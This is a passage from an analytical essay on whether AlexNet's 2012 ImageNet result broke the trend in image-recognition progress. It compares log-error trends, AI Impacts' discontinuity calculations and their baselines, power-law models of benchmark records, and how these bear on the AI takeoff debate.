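MNIST seemed to support this. Constantin wrote that its error rate had halved in five years and then taken another twenty to halve again. The second halving actually took about ten years, as the lowest error fell from 0.40% in 2003 to 0.21% by June 2013. Progress had therefore slowed by a factor of about two, not four.

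After readers objected to the use of percentages, Constantin added a correction at the top of the post, accepting that gains measured this way must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Constantin now wrote that, on a log error scale, ImageNet performance had improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, "with a discontinuity in 2012".

Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) nevertheless quotes the view that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Constantin was right that percentages exaggerate the slowdown, but ImageNet error fell more slowly after 2015 even on the log scale.

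### The second post

In a follow-up post, Constantin plotted log error for six more image recognition benchmarks, using a crowdsourced list of papers. All except possibly MNIST showed steady improvement, and some were clearly linear. Constantin then showed the ImageNet chart again on the new scale and commented that it "too, looks linear", this time without mentioning a discontinuity.

Constantin's main interest had shifted to whether more computing power would keep producing better results. If error halves at regular intervals while computing power doubles at regular intervals, each doubling of computing power goes with the same proportional cut in error. Constantin took this as a sign that returns to computing power were not falling. This reasoning depends on researchers' use of computing power having grown at a steady rate, such as that of Moore's law. If it grew faster, each doubling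 went with a smaller cut in error.

The six new charts cannot show whether 2012 was a break because, as Constantin noted, all but a few of their earliest points came from deep learning. A straight line through such points shows that deep networks improved steadily, but not how they compared with earlier methods.

### How one series fits both descriptions

The ImageNet series includes two results from before deep learning. The table compares the winning errors with two simple trends on the log error scale. One is the least-squares straight line for all seven contests from 2010 to 2016. The other continues the rate of progress between the first two contests.

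| Year | Winning error | Log error, −log₂(e) | Best straight line | 2010–2011 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 1.83 | 34.6% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1.96 | 22.9% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 2.61 | 15.1% | 23.6% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 3.09 | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 3.91 | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 4.81 | 4.4% | 18.0% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 5.06 | 2.9% | 16.4% |

The straight line, along which error halves 0.60 times a year, accounts for 97% of the variation in log error. AlexNet's error was slightly higher than the line predicts for 2012, so someone who saw only this chart could fairly call the trend linear.

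AlexNet's 16.4% error, however, was well below the trend from the first two contests, which gives 23.6% for 2012 and does not reach 16.4% until 2016. Anyone following the results as they came out would have seen a discontinuity.

A straight line through the raw error percentages accounts for 95% of their variation, even though Constantin had first read the same progress as a sharp rise followed by a slowdown. This fit is weak evidence that the decline was linear, because almost any series that falls steadily for seven years lies close to some straight line.

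The straight line also fails when extended backwards. It reaches 99.5%, the error of random guessing, in the middle of 2007. Programs in that year's PASCAL VOC contest were already far better than chance at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, so error cannot have been falling at 0.60 halvings a year for long before 2010, and the rate must have increased at some point. Feature pipelines improved slowly on the fixed 2010 test images until 2013, which suggests that the increase came with the switch to convolutional networks.

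Constantin's correction describes progress as "roughly linear" with a "discontinuity". The figures do not support reading this as a steady rate interrupted by a single jump. If the rate was the same before and after AlexNet, the best fit is 0.64 halvings a year, with a jump in 2012 of 0.23 halvings towards higher error, because the gain from 2010 to 2011 was far below the later yearly rate, while AlexNet's was close to it. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if "discontinuity" means a change of slope and "linear" refers to the years from 2012 onwards. Constantin's second post suggests this reading, because it describes progress as steady "since the advent of deep learning".

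### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's collection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, launched a public collection of AI benchmark results in June 2017. Peter Eckersley, its chief computer scientist, wrote in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* that the project aimed to find the "ratio of hype to real progress". EFF also wanted to know which kinds of AI already required legal, political or safety work.

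The collection was Eckersley and Nasser's notebook, the source of some of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures in earlier sections. It divided AI into problems, such as recognising images, and listed dated scores for each benchmark. For image recognition, it plotted scores on ImageNet, MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, SVHN and MSRC-21, the last of which tests how well programs label the regions of a picture.

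Only ImageNet, MNIST and MSRC-21 had results from before July 2011. On MSRC-21, the best share of correctly labelled pixels was 87.0% in 2010 and 86.8% in 2014. None of the listed methods has a name that suggests a neural network, so the series shows older techniques levelling off but provides no comparison with deep learning. The notebook also listed dozens of PASCAL VOC detection scores as not yet imported. Its charts therefore left out one of the clearest breaks, R-CNN's large lead over earlier detectors.

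The ImageNet chart covered 2010 to 2017. For 2014 it used the runner-up's error of 7.4% instead of GoogLeNet's 6.7%, which makes progress look smaller in 2014 and larger in 2015. It also plotted results by date instead of by contest year, with almost 14 months between the first two winners and less than 12 between the second winner and AlexNet. By those dates, the rate of progress rises sixfold in 2012, from 0.11 to 0.67 halvings of the error rate per year, compared with fivefold by contest year.

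Eckersley and Nasser did not say whether 2012 was a break in the trend. They wrote that they were ultimately interested in the data's implications but were concentrating on gathering it for now. A magazine article reposted by Strategic Study India (2017) described the charts as showing rapid progress in image recognition since 2012. This is accurate, but it does not compare those years with the years before.

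The collection was not an independent check on the earlier readings either, because *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* lists both Grace's survey and Constantin's first post among the works that inspired it or supplied data. EFF stopped updating it after 2017. Neither EFF nor the earlier analysts had calculated how many years ahead of the trend AlexNet was. AI Impacts later estimated that it was less than ten years ahead.

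## The AI Impacts discontinuity test of 2020 and later statistical work

In February 2020, AI Impacts published an estimate of how many years early AlexNet's result came, which earlier analysts had not calculated. At the rate of progress between the two previous contests, AlexNet was about 3 years early measured by raw error, 4 by log error and 6 by reciprocal error. All three figures are below ten years, the smallest lead AI Impacts counted as substantial. The arithmetic is right, but the earlier trend consists of only two results, and other defensible baselines give leads from 2.5 to 17 years. The method also examines one result at a time, so it cannot show whether progress became permanently faster.

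### How AI Impacts looked for discontinuities

AI Impacts wanted to find out how often technologies jump ahead of their trends, as a guide to whether AI might do so. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, on subjects ranging from cotton gins to ship sizes. Because they looked for cases likely to contain jumps, they treat the share of trends with a jump as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

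For each new record, the researchers decided what the earlier trend had been. According to the AI Impacts guide, they normally required at least two earlier points and assumed either a straight line or an exponential curve. They calculated the old rate of progress as the average rate between the trend's first and last points, without fitting a line to the points in between. The formula subtracts the years that actually passed, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has no discontinuity.

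A lead of 10 to 100 years counts as a moderate discontinuity, and a lead of 100 years or more as a large one. The project found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but its researchers judged only 20 to be "robust", meaning that they clearly departed from a well-established trend.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a robust discontinuity. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts estimates that they were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend, so no plausible change in the baseline would bring them below the threshold.

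### The AlexNet calculation, line by line

The calculation for AlexNet used the winning top-5 errors of 2010, 2011 and 2012. The table repeats it on the three scales that AI Impacts used.

| Step | Raw error (points) | Log error (halvings) | Reciprocal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner, 28.2% | 28.2 | 1.826 | 3.546 |
| 2011 winner, 25.8% | 25.8 | 1.955 | 3.876 |
| AlexNet, 16.4% | 16.4 | 2.608 | 6.098 |
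| Progress from 2010 to 2011 | 2.4 | 0.128 | 0.330 |
| Progress from 2011 to 2012 | 9.4 | 0.654 | 2.222 |
| Years of progress at the old rate | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Lead, after subtracting one year | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

On the raw scale, AlexNet's error rate was 9.4 percentage points lower than the previous winner's. Error had been falling by 2.4 points a year, so AlexNet made 3.9 years of progress in one year, a lead of 2.9 years. The log-odds scale, which AI Impacts did not use, gives a lead of 3.7 years.

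AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of the three scales. Grace's summary describes AlexNet as "only a few years ahead" of a very short trend.

The ten-year threshold was very hard to reach in this contest. To be ten years early, AlexNet needed to make eleven years of progress in one. At 2.4 points a year, that is 26.4 points, more than the previous winner's entire error. Even a program that made no mistakes would have been only 9.75 years early, so a moderate discontinuity was impossible in 2012 on the raw scale. On the log scale, AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.7%, which no contest winner reached until 2014. On the reciprocal scale, it would have needed 13.3%, which the 2013 winner beat.

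The verdict therefore rules out a leap like that of nuclear weapons, but a program could have done much better than AlexNet and still received the same verdict.

### How much two points can support

AI Impacts called the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous" and treated it as a straight line for simplicity. There were only two earlier results, the usual minimum for calculating a discontinuity.

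The trend's rate is as uncertain as its shape, because it depends on which teams happened to enter. NEC and Illinois won in 2010 by more than 5 percentage points. Without them, Xerox would have won that year with an error of 33.6%, and its own 25.8% in 2011 would have looked like very fast progress. AlexNet would then have been 0.2 years ahead of the trend on raw error, 0.7 years on log error and 1.5 years on reciprocal error.

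If Xerox had instead missed the 2011 contest, Amsterdam would have won with 31.0%, a higher error rate than the 2010 winner's. The formula would have produced no meaningful result, because there would have been no earlier progress to extrapolate.

An estimate of "4 years" for AlexNet's lead on the log scale is more precise than the data allow. The lead would have been 7.6 years if the 2010 winner's error had been one percentage point lower, and 2.7 years if it had been one point higher.

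The project's other AI trend, the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had a longer record. Grace writes that chess progress was so smooth that a point in 2008 stands out even though it was only four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet's lead on the log scale was about the same size, but its baseline was too short to show whether a four-year deviation was unusual. With such a short baseline, a twelve-year lead would have passed the threshold but might not have been robust.

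### Measuring AlexNet against the feature pipelines of 2012

Another way to estimate the old rate is to compare the best feature pipelines of 2010 and 2012. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%, and the 2012 runner-up, from Tokyo, had 26.2%, an improvement of 1 point a year. AlexNet beat the Tokyo entry by 9.8 points, which puts it 9.8 years ahead on raw error. The same calculation gives 12.7 years on log error and 16.9 on reciprocal error. AI Impacts did not use this baseline. With it, AlexNet would have been a moderate discontinuity on the log and reciprocal scales and just short of one on raw error.

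There is a good case for this baseline. It compares AlexNet with the program that would have won if the Toronto team had not entered. It also covers two years of progress instead of one, so it depends less on a single good or bad entry. Tokyo's score was typical of the leading feature pipelines, since the next two finished within 0.9 points of it.

One objection is that the baseline relies on hindsight, because nobody knew before the contest that the best pipeline would do slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AI Impacts measured how far a result departed from the prior trend, which is the right comparison for judging how surprised observers should have been. Tokyo's score is more useful for judging how much the new method improved on the old one.

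A second problem is that the calculation uses Tokyo's 26.2% as the best error for 2012 without AlexNet, although Xerox had already reached 25.8%. AI Impacts normally track the best known result at each date, which would have stayed at 25.8%. Using that figure reduces the leads to 7.8, 10.2 and 13.5 years.

The most serious objection is that the categories changed and the 2012 images may have been harder, raising error by about a percentage point, which would make the pipelines' progress look slower than it was. Results on the fixed 2010 test images avoid this problem. The best ordinary pipelines reduced error on those images from 28.2% in 2010 to 23.6% in 2013, while a single AlexNet network reached 17.0%.

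| Baseline | Raw error (years) | Log error (years) | Reciprocal error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners, 2010 and 2011 (AI Impacts) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Best pipelines of 2010 and 2011, fixed images | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Best ordinary pipelines, 2010 to 2013, fixed images | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Contest record without AlexNet, 2010 to 2012 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| 2010 winner to 2012 runner-up | 9.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

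The second row shows that the change of categories hardly affected AI Impacts' own result. The change matters much more for the comparison with Tokyo, where the improvement over two years was only 2 points.

The third row is probably the best estimate of AlexNet's lead over the older technology, because it covers three years and uses the same images throughout. It still depends on hindsight, and the researchers behind the 2013 pipeline already knew about AlexNet. The figures are also for a single network. Averaging five networks cut AlexNet's error in the contest by about a tenth, and a similar gain on the older images would raise the leads to about 6, 8 and 11 years.

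AI Impacts' figures of 3 to 6 years probably understate AlexNet's advantage over feature pipelines, because the pipelines improved more slowly after 2011 than in the year before. The verdict that the lead was less than ten years is more likely right than wrong, but it is close on some scales. A five-year threshold would have reversed that verdict in most rows of the table.

### Why a test of single results misses a change of slope

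AI Impacts' calculation stops in 2012. The next table extends it to the later contests to show what the method can and cannot detect. The middle column gives the test result for each winner on the log error scale, using the average rate since 2010 as the old trend. The last column gives each winner's total lead over the 2010–2011 trend, which is held fixed.

| Contest | Lead in the yearly test (years) | Total lead over the 2010–2011 trend (years) |
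|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2013 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| 2014 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
| 2015 | 0.8 | 18.2 |
| 2016 | −0.6 | 19.2 |
| 2017 | −0.2 | 21.4 |

No single winner comes near the ten-year threshold. After 2012 every result is within a year of its updated trend, because each fast year raises the rate of progress expected for the next. Yet the total lead over the old trend passes ten years in 2014 and reaches 21 years in 2017. If AlexNet had been a one-time jump, the total lead would have stayed at about 4 years.

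To account for changes in the rate of progress, the researchers' guide allows them to start a new trend when progress speeds up, normally after two unusually fast results in a row. This improves the forecast for the next result, but it also means that a faster rate becomes the expected rate without ever counting as a discontinuity.

Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace took this to mean that a discontinuity makes further fast progress much more likely, but called it a quick observation that needed checking. The rate of progress on ImageNet also changed in 2012, although AlexNet did not meet the project's definition of a discontinuity.

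One of the project's largest discontinuities may help to explain how a change of technology produces a step. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the fastest ocean liners on an Atlantic crossing. But aeroplanes could not yet fly that far, so they were absent from the record for crossing times while they got faster. When one first flew across nonstop in 1919, its average speed was about four times the liners' record. In AI Impacts' data on military transport, this was a discontinuity of 351 years.

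The ImageNet record had a similar but smaller gap, because nobody entered a convolutional network before 2012. The sudden drop in error that year partly reflects the timing of that first entry. Error then fell faster than before because the networks were improving quickly.

Fitting curves to a whole series can distinguish a one-time jump from a change in the rate of improvement. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. On those measures, the reasoning models had made a one-time jump and were also improving two to three times as fast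 as the older models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to at least four or five data points before testing its predictions. ImageNet had only two data points before AlexNet, so nobody could have run such a test in 2012. All eight contests together provide enough data to draw separate lines for the earlier methods and the convolutional networks on the log error scale. The best-fitting line for the convolutional networks, extended back one year, gives an error of 24% for 2011, not far below Xerox's 25.8%. The change of slope therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop in error in 2012.

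*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) considers only the slope of progress in language models. It examines 13 OpenAI models using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. On ImageNet, the rate of progress rose between four- and fivefold after 2011. The size of such a ratio depends on how fast progress was in the earlier period. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, so the sudden improvement may consist largely of delayed progress arriving at once. If feature pipelines improved slowly in their final period, the change on ImageNet would be exaggerated in the same way.

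### How unusual was a jump of AlexNet's size?

AI Impacts compared AlexNet with earlier ImageNet results. Another approach is to compare AlexNet's improvement with the typical improvement across many benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 machine learning benchmarks, up to November 2021.

Their starting point was speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. It has much longer series of records than machine learning, and these showed that improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate. Erdil and Sevilla then fitted a similar model to the machine learning benchmarks:

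log(L(R_t) − L(R_{t+1})) = a + b·log(t) + noise

R_t is the error rate of the t-th record on a benchmark, and L(R) = log(R/(1 − R)) converts it to log-odds. The left side is the logarithm of the size of an improvement. The number a sets the typical size of the first improvement, and b sets how quickly later ones shrink. Most benchmarks had too few records to estimate a separate trend for each. In the model, their values of a therefore vary around a common average, so data from all the benchmarks help predict each one.

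The average estimates were −1.545 for a and −0.573 for b, so the typical first improvement is e^−1.545, or 0.21 units of log-odds (in natural logarithms). The second is 0.14 and the tenth is 0.06. Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by predicting the latest improvement on 254 benchmarks. Its average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement.

Individual improvements vary widely around these typical sizes. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so the largest improvement in the central 95% is roughly 54 times the smallest. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that at most about one in fifty improvements is more than ten times as large as recent ones, but that such improvements cannot be ruled out.

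The 2011 winner had improved on the 2010 winner by 0.122 units of log-odds, and AlexNet improved on the 2011 winner by 0.572, or 4.7 times as much. This was less than a tenfold jump, which would have meant an error of about 9%. In the model, the typical second improvement on a benchmark is 0.14, a quarter of AlexNet's. Allowing for noise and differences between benchmarks, the chance of a second improvement at least as large as AlexNet's is about one in ten, so by this standard AlexNet's improvement was large but not extraordinary.

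This calculation has a different weakness from AI Impacts'. The model counts records, not years, so it treats an improvement after a month the same as one after a decade. It can show that a step was unusually large, but not that it came unusually early.

The model also leaves out lasting changes in the rate of progress. Erdil and Sevilla noticed that some games in the speedrunning data switched from slow to much faster progress, but they did not try to model these trend breaks because only a few of the 25 series had one and none seemed to have two. Their equation for machine learning has no term for such a break either. A permanent acceleration would show up in the model as a run of surprisingly large improvements.

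ImageNet had such a run from 2012 to 2017, when every winner's improvement was 2.4 to 7.8 times the typical size in the model. The chance that six improvements would be so large on average is about one in a hundred, compared with one in ten for AlexNet's alone. The contest exaggerates this pattern because it took place only once a year, so a winner's gain could combine several smaller records from the months in between. ImageNet is also not a random choice of benchmark, since it is famous partly because progress on it was so fast. Even so, the sustained progress after AlexNet is harder to explain as chance than AlexNet's own result.

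### Do researchers stop once they beat the record?

Smooth progress on a benchmark may partly reflect how researchers work. A team usually needs only a new record to publish a paper, so after setting one it has little reason to spend more months lowering the error further. A powerful new technique may therefore first appear as a small improvement, and later teams will achieve the rest of the gain.

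The ImageNet error curve alone can understate the importance of a new technique. For example, batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training, and removing it from later networks would have greatly increased their error. Yet the paper that introduced it in 2015 lowered the best published top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

If this behaviour is common, record data such as Erdil and Sevilla's understate how often a single idea makes a large difference. It would also be risky to infer from smooth benchmark curves that progress will stay smooth when researchers have stronger reasons to develop a technique as fully as they can.

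The argument applies less well to the ImageNet contest than to published records. Contest teams submit results by a deadline without knowing how well their rivals will do. Beating last year's winner may not be enough to beat this year's entrants, so teams have reason to keep lowering their error until the deadline. AlexNet finished almost 10 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, far more than it needed to win. The 2015 contest winner, ResNet, likewise made about a quarter fewer errors than the network with batch normalisation did earlier that year.

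Stopping early also has little effect on the rate of progress over several years. If one team leaves part of a gain for the next, the first step is smaller and the second is larger, but the total stays the same. The argument is therefore a reason to be careful with the size of individual jumps, which AI Impacts measured, but a much weaker reason to doubt that error fell faster after 2012.

### AlexNet and the debate about AI takeoff

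AI Impacts studied discontinuities because of a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from having modest effects to transforming the world. In a 2021 exchange, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued about whether weaker systems would give clear warning before very powerful ones appeared. Christiano expected the world economy to double in four years before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky thought that AI might have little effect on the economy until it suddenly became overwhelming.

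Christiano argued that progress is usually steady in whatever people are trying hard to improve, and that sudden changes are more common in features that nobody is optimising. Grace's data offer some support for this, since trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Error on ImageNet was the main target of the contest, so on this view it should have changed fairly smoothly. A lead of less than ten years is consistent with that.

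Yudkowsky replied that people can always find precursors of a new system in hindsight, and that precursors do not guarantee smooth results. He argued, for example, that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best human players, added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength.

AlexNet fits part of this description. Almost every component had a precursor, but none of those precursors had lowered the error on ImageNet. A forecaster who followed only that contest had no warning, though smaller benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 provided some.

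Another participant in the wider takeoff debate cited AlexNet, and the move of neural networks to graphics processors, as an unusually favourable jump. The participant thought such jumps made AI more likely to pass a given milestone, but expected most milestones to fall in the ordinary periods between jumps.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts progress as discontinuous if either capability or its rate of change jumps suddenly. The change of slope on ImageNet would qualify under this definition if it happened abruptly, but it does not qualify under AI Impacts' definition, however long the faster progress lasts.

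Some critics reject trend lines here altogether. They point out that ImageNet error rates kept falling only because a new technology replaced the old one, and that nobody solved ImageNet with support vector machines. On this view, a smooth curve is the sum of many separate breakthroughs, and anyone who extends it assumes that the next one will come in time to continue the trend.

The feature pipelines' record supports these critics. On the fixed 2010 images, the pipelines' error fell by 0.086 halvings a year from 2010 to 2013. At that pace, starting from 23.6% in 2013, they would have needed about 40 years to reach the 2.25% error of the 2017 contest winner. AlexNet's lead over the pipelines in 2012 equaled only a small fraction of those 40 years of progress, so a measurement made that year greatly understated how large deep learning's lead would become.
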